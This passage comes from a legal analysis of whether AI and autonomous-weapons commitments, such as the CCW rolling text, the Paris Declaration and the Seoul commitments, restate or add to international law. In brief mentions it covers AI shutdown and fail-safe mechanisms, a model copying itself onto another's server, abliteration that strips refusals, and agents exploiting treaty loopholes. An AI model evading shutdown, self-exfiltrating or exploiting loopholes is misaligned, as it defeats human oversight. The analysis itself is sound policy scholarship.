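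Requiring a means of deactivation would also go beyond existing law if the requirement covered every long search, wherever it took place. An army might send the same drone over a stretch of sea that it has good reason to believe contains only enemy warships. That use could be lawful without any means of deactivation, but an unconditional requirement would prohibit it.

For states that are not party to Protocol I, such as the United States, the comparison is with customary law. Lawyers usually describe the customary rule as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. This makes it more clearly a duty of conduct, and makes it slightly easier for such a state to argue that fitting a receiver to a small, cheap drone was not feasible.

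### Off switches that states wrote into treaties

When states have wanted weapons to switch themselves off, they have often written this requirement into a treaty. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, both navies laid mines that later drifted into shipping lanes and killed civilians, many of them Chinese. The Hague Convention on submarine mines, which followed in 1907, forbids its parties to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. Parties whose mines did not yet meet these requirements promised to convert them as soon as possible.

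The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is far more exact. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that disables the mine when a component such as the battery runs down. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

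Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless the army places them in a marked, guarded area and keeps civilians out with a fence or by other means. A mine without a self-destruct mechanism can therefore be lawful under the protocol in such an area but unlawful in an open field. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". The negotiators matched the design rule to the danger that each use creates, much as the answer differs between the drone and the missile.

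These treaties suggest that the general duties did not already require such mechanisms. Nobody could derive a figure of one in a thousand from a duty to take precautions. The transition periods also suggest this, because governments don't usually give each other years to stop doing something they already consider illegal. A party to the 1996 protocol could put off full compliance for up to nine years for mines it had produced before the protocol entered into force.

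But states often write down duties they already have. In the 1948 Genocide Convention, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law. The 1907 mines convention requires a warring state to notify shipping of its minefields as soon as military needs permit, and this rule turned out to reflect a broader duty. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ based Albania's duty to warn partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and did not rely on the convention, which applies in wartime. In *Nicaragua*, it applied the principles behind the convention to the mines that the United States had laid without warning. A government could not have escaped the duty to warn by arguing that states had needed a treaty to express it.

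This reply works for the duty to warn but is harder to apply to the off switch. In neither case did the judges hold that a mine must become harmless after an hour even where no treaty requires it. A written rule may confirm a general duty that already exists while adding exact technical requirements. The more detailed the design rule, and the more time states allow for adapting to it, the less likely it is that they were only recording existing law.

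Protocol I does not mention off switches, which is therefore some evidence that there is no general duty to install them in AI weapons. This omission does not excuse the owner of the drone with no receiver, who cannot perform a duty that the Protocol states explicitly.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Developers could try to build the law into a system. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that generally obey their users but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy. States would first agree on an "AI-guiding treaty", and each would then configure its agents to follow it. If two governments agreed not to attack each other's power grids, for example, an agent would refuse an officer's order to shut down the other country's grid.

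The proposal is meant to help a government convince its rivals that it will keep a promise to restrain its AI agents. Letting rivals monitor everything the agents do would expose military secrets, and the agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty, with or without orders. According to the article, treaty-following agents could let states make promises that others can verify and that largely enforce themselves, if the remaining technical and legal problems are solved. The agents would not have legal duties of their own. The article argues that international law should attribute their actions to the state that deploys them.

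The idea builds on research into AI that obeys domestic law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, summarise discussions among more than forty scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025. They think the case for such AI is strongest for AI agents used by government. Lawsuits and prosecutions deter officials less than they deter private companies, because immunity rules protect many officials and a president may pardon others. It therefore helps if the agent refuses an unlawful order.

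*Treaty-Following AI* describes the use of treaty-following agents as a commitment that states could choose to make, beginning with new treaties on advanced AI. It does not argue that states must already use such agents, and it leaves duties under other treaties to future research. This leaves open whether good faith might require these agents for treaties already in force.

The argument for such a duty starts with the people whom agents replace. A soldier who is ordered to shoot prisoners may refuse, out of conscience or because he fears a trial. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that an agent designed only to do what its user wants lacks these motives by default. A government that replaces soldiers and officials with agents that obey every order therefore removes a safeguard that the drafters of older treaties could take for granted. If a reliable refusal function were available at almost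 no cost, it would also be one of the means at the state's disposal. A government that switched it off before letting an agent choose targets would struggle to show that it had acted in good faith.

That argument supports a narrower duty than the proposal would create. The state has to keep its agents' conduct within the law, but it can often do this without making them treaty-following. It could have an officer approve every serious step, deny the agent access to weapons, run a separate program that blocks forbidden actions, or give the task back to people. Good faith would require a treaty-following agent only if the state insisted on using an agent and no other safeguard worked as well. This could happen in tasks that move too fast for human approval, but it would have to be shown for each task. A promise to make *all* government agents treaty-following would therefore be a new undertaking.

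Such a promise would probably add to the law even where the agents followed a treaty that already binds the state. No agent will judge every case correctly, so designers must decide how an agent should behave when it is unsure. Suppose it refuses any action that it estimates has more than a 5 percent chance of violating the treaty. If its estimates are accurate, it will block nine lawful actions for every unlawful one among those it rates at 10 percent. A state may have good reasons to accept this, but it would be giving up actions that the treaty allows.

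The designers must also decide how the agent should interpret the treaty. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent should stick to the text or look to the law's purpose. For treaties, Article 31(1) requires attention to both but gives no rule for weighing them in a hard case. An agent that reads too literally might find the loopholes the proposal is supposed to close, while one that relies too heavily on purpose might refuse orders the parties meant to permit. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting states agree on special rules of interpretation, or on a tribunal to settle disputes. Either would be a further commitment that existing treaties do not contain.

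Another proposal repeats existing law in its aim but goes beyond it in its method. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The UN Charter already forbids the United States to destroy another state by force, but it does not require any government to write that prohibition into a model's instructions. Patell and Guest recommend considering this step because it might make a war less likely.

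## What did the autonomous weapons talks treat as old duties and as new limits?

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years and have spent much of that time arguing about which limits already exist. In 2023 the treaty's parties, who now number 128, asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025). The elements could therefore end up in a binding protocol or a political declaration. The group worked by consensus, so any party could block a sentence.

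The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is the best one to compare with existing law because it predates most of the cuts of 2026. It has five parts, called boxes. Box I describes lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in. Box II sets out general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), Box III contains prohibitions and requirements for autonomous weapons, Box IV lists precautions over a weapon's life cycle, and Box V deals with responsibility.

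*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair told observers in January 2026 that Box II focuses on existing IHL obligations and Box III on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch replied that the first five paragraphs of Box III largely reiterate existing law. Both descriptions can be right, because a rule can apply specifically to autonomous weapons and still forbid nothing that was previously allowed.

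### Eight provisions compared with the law

The table sorts eight provisions by whether they restate existing law, specify it or add to it.

| Provision | Key words | Compared with existing law | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate | "prohibited in all circumstances" | Restates | IHL already forbids every state to use them |
| No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited | "prohibited" | Restates | Applies only "as required by IHL" |
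| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "is needed" | Specifies, if control can come before launch | Leaves the form of control open |
| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | "should" | Specifies | The state picks limits that make the effects predictable |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system itself | "should" | Adds | Rules out some self-adjusting weapons with lawful uses at sea |
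| Use against military objects only | "should" | Adds | Rules out attacks on soldiers, whom IHL allows armies to target |
| Legal review of new weapons | "should" | Restates for parties to Additional Protocol I, adds for most others | Article 36 binds only the Protocol's parties |
| Measures against unintended bias | "should", "as much as possible" | Specifies where bias endangers civilians, otherwise adds | The duty of precaution covers only part of the problem |

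The ban on uncontrollable effects is easy to classify as an old duty because it applies only "as required by IHL", so it cannot rule out anything that IHL allows. The same is true of the drafters' statement that autonomous weapons "may only be used in accordance with IHL". A state that accepts such provisions takes on no new limits, but they can still help an officer see which rule an unpredictable system is likely to break.

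Human judgement and control is harder to classify as an old duty or a new limit, because the answer depends on what "control" means. IHL already requires people to make certain decisions before an attack. If an army can exercise control in advance, by choosing the type of target, the area and the time, the provision describes a way to comply with IHL without specifying its form. If someone had to be able to intervene until impact, the provision would rule out homing missiles that nobody can recall. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's work, Türkiye's delegate supported the first reading, saying that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The statement appears in the United Nations transcript, which was produced by software and is not an official record.

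Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused to accept the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. This would have shifted the focus from the weapon to the officer. An officer who honestly and carefully concluded that a system would hit only soldiers could meet that standard even if nobody could stop the system afterwards. Many delegations thought the proposed phrase was too weak to protect civilians.

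The limit on self-modification adds to existing law, though a state could avoid much of its effect. Suppose a navy sends a drone to hunt submarines in waters where it has good reason to believe that only warships sail. When the drone's sonar shows that the submarines have moved, the drone extends its own search area to follow them. A legal adviser could approve that under existing law, but under the rolling text, states should ensure that a system cannot make such a change without human intervention. The navy could respond by authorising the whole sea from the start, so that the drone never leaves its parameters. The provision therefore has an effect only if the limits on area and duration are tight, and the state sets those limits itself.

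The restriction to military objects goes further than IHL, which allows attacks on combatants and on civilian objects that have become military objectives, such as a bus carrying troops. Read literally, the December text excluded both as targets for autonomous weapons, since a soldier is not an object and a bus is not a military object. But the restriction used "should" and was the last item in a list of control measures. Human Rights Watch evidently did not think this was enough, since in January it asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that target people.

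Whether the provision on bias restates an old duty or sets a new limit depends on its wording. A system that mistakes farmers for fighters more often in one region than in another puts civilians at risk, and the duty to take feasible precautions already covers that. A system that recognises one model of tank better than another is also biased, but no rule of IHL requires its owner to correct this for its own sake. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Ukraine asked during the final session for "must" instead of "should", arguing that bias mitigation is part of precautions and that precautions are "a duty, not an option". Peru wanted to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible". IHL uses the same feasibility standard for precautions, so Peru's change would have brought the provision closer to existing law and made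 Ukraine's "must" easier to defend.

### What the verbs show

The rolling text mostly uses "prohibited" for acts that international law already forbids, and it uses "should" for provisions that would place new limits on states. States readily accept strong wording when it describes duties they already have.

The word "should" therefore does not show whether a measure is already a legal duty for some states. It applies both to the restriction to military objects, which the law does not require, and to weapons reviews, which the law requires of the parties to Protocol I but not of every participant in the talks.

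"Is needed" avoids the problem because it states what compliance takes without telling anyone to do anything. The next paragraph then says that states "should ensure" the same judgement and control. "Must" appears mainly in Box V, for example in the duty to ensure individual accountability in accordance with states' obligations under IHL. It also appears at the end of Box III, which says the prohibitions, requirements and measures "must be taken into account" in design and development. This applies directly to design, but a developer can take a measure into account and then decide against it.

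One paragraph used "shall" in directing states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This probably added to the law, because the general rules of IHL mainly restrict how armies use weapons, and a state can stockpile an indiscriminate weapon without using it. When states have wanted to ban possession as well, as with anti-personnel mines, they have done so by treaty.

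The paragraph also let states keep a minimum number of such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. According to Acheson, the chair explained that this exception came from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Other participants answered that the convention bans a defined set of weapons by treaty, whereas the group would be suggesting that states may keep weapons whose use IHL already forbids.

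On 3 September 2026 the chair deleted the whole paragraph. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, but "should" risked "watering down existing obligations". Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The chair's concern about "should" made sense for transfers in particular, because a state that knowingly supplies an indiscriminate weapon for use in a war may already be violating its duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. The weaker verb could have made that duty look optional.

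### "In addition to their legal obligations"

The same problem caused a dispute about the opening words of Box IV, under which states, "in addition to their legal obligations, should" take six kinds of measures. The first is to conduct legal reviews of new weapons.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already obliges Norway, as a party, to review new weapons, so a review cannot be something Norway does on top of its legal obligations. Human Rights Watch asked the group to delete the phrase for this reason. It added that the life-cycle provisions should not carry "explicitly less weight" than the rest of the text, especially if the text became a treaty. Other observers made a similar complaint about testing and training, which the text also framed as recommendations.

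A drafter could have meant the phrase as a safeguard, to make clear that the list leaves every legal duty intact. The phrase is also accurate for states outside the Protocol, such as Türkiye, at least if custom does not require reviews. Türkiye must not use unlawful weapons, but it could adopt a lawful one without a formal review and break no rule. A sentence that calls for reviews therefore goes beyond the law for Türkiye but restates it for Norway, which is a party to the Protocol. The mistake was to apply the phrase to both states when it fits only Türkiye.

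Ukraine tried to avoid the division between parties to the Protocol and other states. Its delegate pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, so you cannot tell from membership how a state behaves. He called weapons review "an emerging standard of international law" and said that the group's text might contribute to its development. If custom already required reviews, the sentence would restate the law for Türkiye too. But by calling the standard "emerging", he conceded that it is not yet law for everyone. And if non-parties review their weapons as a matter of policy, their practice is weak evidence of a legal duty.

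Britain, more modestly, wanted the sentence on reviews to follow the existing legal requirement closely. It saw the real value in the next sentence, which encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily. Article 36 does not oblige a state to show its reviews to anyone, so such exchanges would go beyond what the law requires, but encouraging them does not prohibit anything.

The September drafts replaced "should" with "must" for reviews, an apparent win for Human Rights Watch, but the chair had also amended the paragraph to address "concerns over varying national obligations". On 4 September, Türkiye said it understood every "must" in the text, including the one on reviews, to reflect existing obligations and to apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

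On that reading, the September text requires less of Türkiye than the December text recommended, even though its verb is stronger. Under the December text, every state should review its autonomous weapons, whether or not a treaty required this. Under the September text, Türkiye must do only what it already had to do. It may have had no duty to review weapons, in which case it can comply without reviewing any.

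### The two rules the Red Cross wanted to add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was unusually open about which of its proposals would be new law. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for specific prohibitions and restrictions "additional and complementary to existing IHL". It proposed two insertions so that the text would "not merely restate the provisions of IHL".

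The first would prohibit states in all circumstances from developing or using autonomous weapons that trigger on the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely resembles the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The prohibition covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it would apply even to a prototype that nobody had fired.

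The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat situations in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations. Identifying a person as a soldier is not enough to make an attack lawful, because IHL protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. If a tank driver gets out and surrenders, he gains this protection, but the tank remains a military target. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt the weapons, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

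The argument from risk does not show that every use is already unlawful. Suppose an army switches on an autonomous gun for two minutes while enemy soldiers storm a fenced position that no civilian can get near. A legal adviser might approve this, particularly if an officer watched and could cut the power when somebody surrendered. The proposed ban would still forbid it. The ICRC is therefore right to call the ban an addition to existing law, and it argues that a clear rule would prevent more unlawful killing than case-by-case judgement does.

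The second insertion would restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military *by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. IHL also recognises objectives that become military through their use, purpose or location, but these can lose that status during a mission, while a warship keeps it throughout. The working paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A commander who attacks the bus directly can check its current use, but a machine that received its instructions hours earlier may not have that information.

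The rolling text's clause on military objects had included this restriction, but the draft report of July 2026 left it out. The ICRC wanted it restored. It would rule out some lawful attacks with autonomous weapons, for instance on a civilian truck carrying ammunition along a road that civilians have abandoned. An army with other weapons could still use them to attack the truck, so the restriction would limit it less than a ban on attacking the target at all.

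### What survived until September

The July draft was weaker than its predecessor in some respects, but it required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable in their operation. Human Rights Watch had complained in January that similar language was missing. The ICRC thought the draft, even without its two additions, was a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

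The last session began on 31 August and changed much more. The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records delegates' assessments of what they had agreed. The chair listed prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, risk-mitigation measures and provisions on accountability. France listed what was absent, including reviews of modified systems and limits on how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Panama said some of the practical guidance on how to exercise human control was missing. Austria said a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

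The limit on self-modification seems to have been dropped in the final hours. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye was still stating for the record that a paragraph in the draft did not prevent autonomous functions within mission parameters authorised by a human. A week later, France listed the limit as one of the missing elements.

The provisions that went beyond existing law were generally the least likely to survive. The restriction to military objectives by nature was gone by July, the ban on manufacture and transfer was removed on 3 September, and the limit on self-modification was also dropped. The group never included the ICRC's ban on anti-personnel systems. The bans that restate IHL stayed, as did the provision on human judgement and control, which most states could read as describing how to comply with it. The need for consensus does not explain every loss, though. The United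 States said the group had lacked the time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems.

The report's definition may add something few delegates intended. Paragraph 25 covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that could find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The rolling text had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the difference could matter, although the chair said the new wording means the same thing.

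In a modern military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a separate program may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire. Sari argues that, on a literal reading of the definition, every component that *could* contribute to this might count as part of the weapon, even if it is not itself a weapon or a means of warfare. States might then have to review each component under Article 36. Parties to Protocol I already have a duty to review new weapons, but a duty to review a surveillance camera because its pictures might one day reach a launcher would be new. The definition would create that duty without any change to the sentence about reviews.

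Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Türkiye said that the report should not be a step towards a treaty, and that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as customary law.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia, the United States, the ICRC and the states that want a treaty all agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but disagree about whether it is sufficient.

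Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL, but insisted that states should choose the forms and methods of that control themselves. It also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of war.

That last claim supports the best argument against new limits. An army barred from using one weapon will keep fighting with another. If software identified an ammunition truck more reliably than a tired gunner did, a rule against using the software on trucks would leave the attack to the gunner. IHL handles this reasonably well, because under it the choice of weapon depends on which available means would cause less harm to civilians. A fixed design rule stays the same even after the technology has improved.

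The United States based its position more on legal accuracy. On 3 September its delegate asked that the text state existing legal principles correctly and clearly distinguish them from anything else. This is a fair demand, because if a declaration presents a new ban as settled law, states that never accepted it will face accusations of breaking it. After the report was adopted, the United States asked for more work on how existing IHL rules apply, and for voluntary exchanges about how states implement them. It urged patience, arguing that technology and state practice are changing quickly.

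The United States itself listed the application of existing rules and the review of modified systems among the questions the group had not agreed on. If major military powers cannot agree after a decade on what the law requires, it is hard to maintain that the law already gives commanders and engineers enough guidance. Russia's preference for leaving methods of control to each state is also a problem, because it gives other states little basis for judging whether the control is real.

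Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. At the March session, Pakistan argued that safeguards should be judged by whether they respond to the challenges of this century, not by whether their words already appear in IHL. Both points are persuasive reasons to write new rules, but they do not show that the rules already exist, and Pakistan assumed that they may not.

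Unclear law does not by itself justify a ban. Rules on how to test a system or when a software update requires a new review could remove much of the uncertainty without forbidding any weapon. The ban on anti-personnel systems needs a further argument. The ICRC's point about surrender would be weaker if machines became good at recognising it, but its concern about use by police and armed groups would remain, because they too would find a more capable weapon more attractive.

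Russia and the ICRC both treat a ban on autonomous weapons that target people as a new restriction. Russia opposes the ban because it sees no need for new restrictions, while the ICRC wants it because existing law does not contain such a ban.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty grew quickly before the CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil gave a statement for 42 countries, declaring them ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported this. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

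The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that day that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Russia began by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly critical of both governments, describes how the central sentence then changed.

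Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another sentence suggested that the new text would primarily "clarify" or "codify" existing law and would develop new rules only "where necessary".

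International lawyers have long distinguished codification, which writes down existing law, from progressive development, which creates new rules. The bracketed sentence would have made codification the negotiators' normal task and progressive development an exception. Under a consensus rule, any state could have blocked a finding that an exception was necessary. A group with that mandate could easily have restated the ban on indiscriminate weapons, but it would have had to argue first about whether it could discuss a ban on anti-personnel systems.

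On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" applicable IHL, set out measures to strengthen its implementation and, "where appropriate", develop further rules. The majority then made successive concessions on legal form, moving from a framework protocol to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same kind of instrument without the presumption.

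At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone, although the full title of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) includes the words "prohibitions or restrictions".

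The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the Group of Governmental Experts will do this in 2027 and 2028, and that states put off deciding whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until it is drafted.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" affects what states have promised more than what the group may write. The group can still draft a strict new limit, and states could still adopt its text as a protocol. But "negotiate" would have committed states to bargaining towards an agreement, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have committed them to including some limits. Under the agreed wording, a state can take part for two years, accept only sentences that restate IHL, and then refuse to make even those binding.

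The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", since the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, urges states to revisit the specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the September report had left out.

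## Which other AI commitments ask for more than the law does?

The signatories of the Paris Declaration had an easier task than the diplomats at the weapons conference that opened in Geneva a week later. Any party to the CCW could block a sentence, whereas a government that disliked the Paris text could stay away, as the United States and China did. This left room for stricter promises in places. But the declaration also contains wording that prohibits nothing, and on incident reporting it may require less of states than their existing obligations do.

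### The Paris Declaration

Government.nl lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). In an early report, Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies.

The promises that matter most for design apply only to "developers of frontier models", a term the declaration does not define. OpenAI and Anthropic certainly qualify. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, could reasonably deny that it does. In that case, it has promised much less than its place on the list suggests.

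Some passages promise nothing. Developers "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A company can acknowledge that risk and still release a model's weights with no protection against it. Governments "recognize the need" for clear rules on liability for large-scale damage, but they would not break their word by never writing any. Applied mechanically, the test would put such passages under "restates" because they rule nothing out, but they repeat no law, so it is simpler to leave them out of the comparison.

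The Paris shutdown promise is different, because developers "commit" to it. The nearest existing duty is the due diligence that states owe one another to prevent serious cross-border harm, if that duty covers AI at all. Suppose a developer runs thousands of copies of a new model internally, on different teams' servers, with no central way to halt them. Its government has tested the model and restricted who may use it. The government could plausibly argue that it took reasonable care, and the developer has broken no international rule. The promise still forbids this arrangement, so it requires more than the law does.

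It is hard to tell from the wording how much the declaration's promise of a fail-safe mechanism adds. Engineers call a device fail-safe if it ends up safe when something breaks. A train's air brakes, for example, clamp on when the pressure drops. In that sense the promise is demanding, because a training run would have to stop whenever its monitoring software crashed. But the declaration's examples are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a developer could argue that limiting what the model may do is enough. The declaration also has no rule on when anyone must use the mechanism.

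The promise also covers only operations within the developer's control. That limit is sensible for open-weight models, since Mistral AI cannot switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded. But it excludes a model that has copied itself onto someone else's server, which is one of the main worries about loss of control.

In the sentence on openness, the first promise is much stricter than the second. Developers commit to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", with no exception for trade secrets or for models that they use only internally. They commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and this is qualified again by "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". International law does not require companies to do either, so both promises add to it. But a company that already refuses all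 independent evaluation would have to change little to keep the second promise. The first does not specify who should receive the information, so a confidential briefing to a ministry might be enough.

An earlier paragraph commits all signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without these qualifications. A lawyer would probably conclude that the specific sentence about developers overrides the general one.

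In the same paragraph, the signatories promise to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that the responsible national authorities have set or recognised. The effect of this promise depends on where a company operates. If the standard is already national law, the promise repeats an existing duty. If the authority only recognises a voluntary technical standard, the company takes on a new duty by agreeing to treat it as compulsory. If no authority has set or recognised a standard, the promise adds no duty. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the most obvious authorities are American, so the level of safety they promised in Paris depends largely on the US government, which did not sign.

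For a state, the promise to ensure strict compliance comes close to restating due diligence. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence involves a certain vigilance in enforcing rules as well as adopting them. But a vigilant regulator can still miss a violation, and then the state has not ensured strict compliance. Read literally, the promise adds to the law because it requires a result, though governments would probably read it as a promise to try.

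Existing law may be stricter on incident reporting. The signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but they then mostly recognise that it would be valuable to strengthen existing arrangements and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text sets no deadline and does not define which incidents count. Suppose the Norwegian authorities learn that an AI agent in an Oslo data centre is breaking into the control systems of Swedish hospitals. If the duty to warn from *Corfu Channel* extends to software, Norway must warn Sweden at once, even if it is still exploring a cooperation mechanism.

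States have made firmer promises of this kind before. Within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, they concluded a convention that requires a party to immediately notify the countries a nuclear accident may affect.

Two less prominent promises go further than the law. All signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, which no general rule of international law requires. But each signatory will presumably decide for itself what is sensitive. Governments also commit to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

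The law already protects some of these people. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany violated a Berlin nurse's freedom of expression when its courts upheld her dismissal after she reported understaffing at her care home. A state could comply with that judgment by having its courts reinstate people like her, without running a special channel. The declaration requires one, so it adds to human rights law even for the European signatories. It probably adds more for Canada and Japan, which are outside that court's jurisdiction.

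### Seoul, Hiroshima and New Delhi

The Paris text lists the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 among the efforts it builds on. Sixteen companies made these commitments at the Seoul summit, and several more joined later. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed both texts. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments but not the Paris text.

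The Seoul companies promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is probably the most restrictive promise in any of the company texts, because it can rule out a model entirely, however profitable. International law imposes no similar duty on companies, and even the due diligence it requires of states does not normally involve a numerical or technical limit set in advance.

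Each company sets its own thresholds, which is an obvious weakness, because a company that sets them very high gives up little. Still, the Seoul and Paris promises complement each other, since a developer that signed both has said in what circumstances it will stop and has promised to have a means of stopping. Neither text gives an outsider the power to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

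The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023, without an initial list of corporate signatories. It sets out eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing before release, public reporting on what a system can do and, where technically feasible, ways for people to recognise AI-generated content, such as a watermark. A watermark is a design feature that international law does not generally require, so the code goes further than the law on this point.

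The code also restates the human rights obligations that states already have by law. It then refers companies to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also voluntary for companies, so the reference does not lead to a binding duty.

More than eighty states and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026. It mainly concerns wider access to AI and its benefits, and the joint projects it describes are voluntary. It does not ask anyone to refrain from building or using a system, which may explain why two governments that rejected the Paris text endorsed this one.

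### Military declarations

States had produced at least seven international initiatives on military AI by 2024. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, found that these often repeat existing law's requirement that states limit harm when they use military AI, and that there is little agreement beyond this. Some experts are content with that because they think new norms distract governments from applying the law they have. Sweijs and Romansky prefer norms that go into technical and operational detail and cover the whole chain from production to use. Much of that detail could spell out what existing law requires without adding to it.

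The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy already asks for more than the law does in some respects. The United States launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November, which more than fifty states have endorsed, though Russia and China have not. The declaration specifies existing law by asking states to take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within their international obligations. Because reviews are only an example, a state outside Additional Protocol I can use another method that works, and the declaration avoids the trouble that legal reviews caused in Geneva.

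The declaration also asks for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For targeting software, this makes the existing legal duty to take precautions more specific. But the declaration covers military AI in general. An army does not violate international humanitarian law if its warehouse software keeps ordering the wrong supplies and nobody can turn it off, so for that software the declaration asks for more than the law does.

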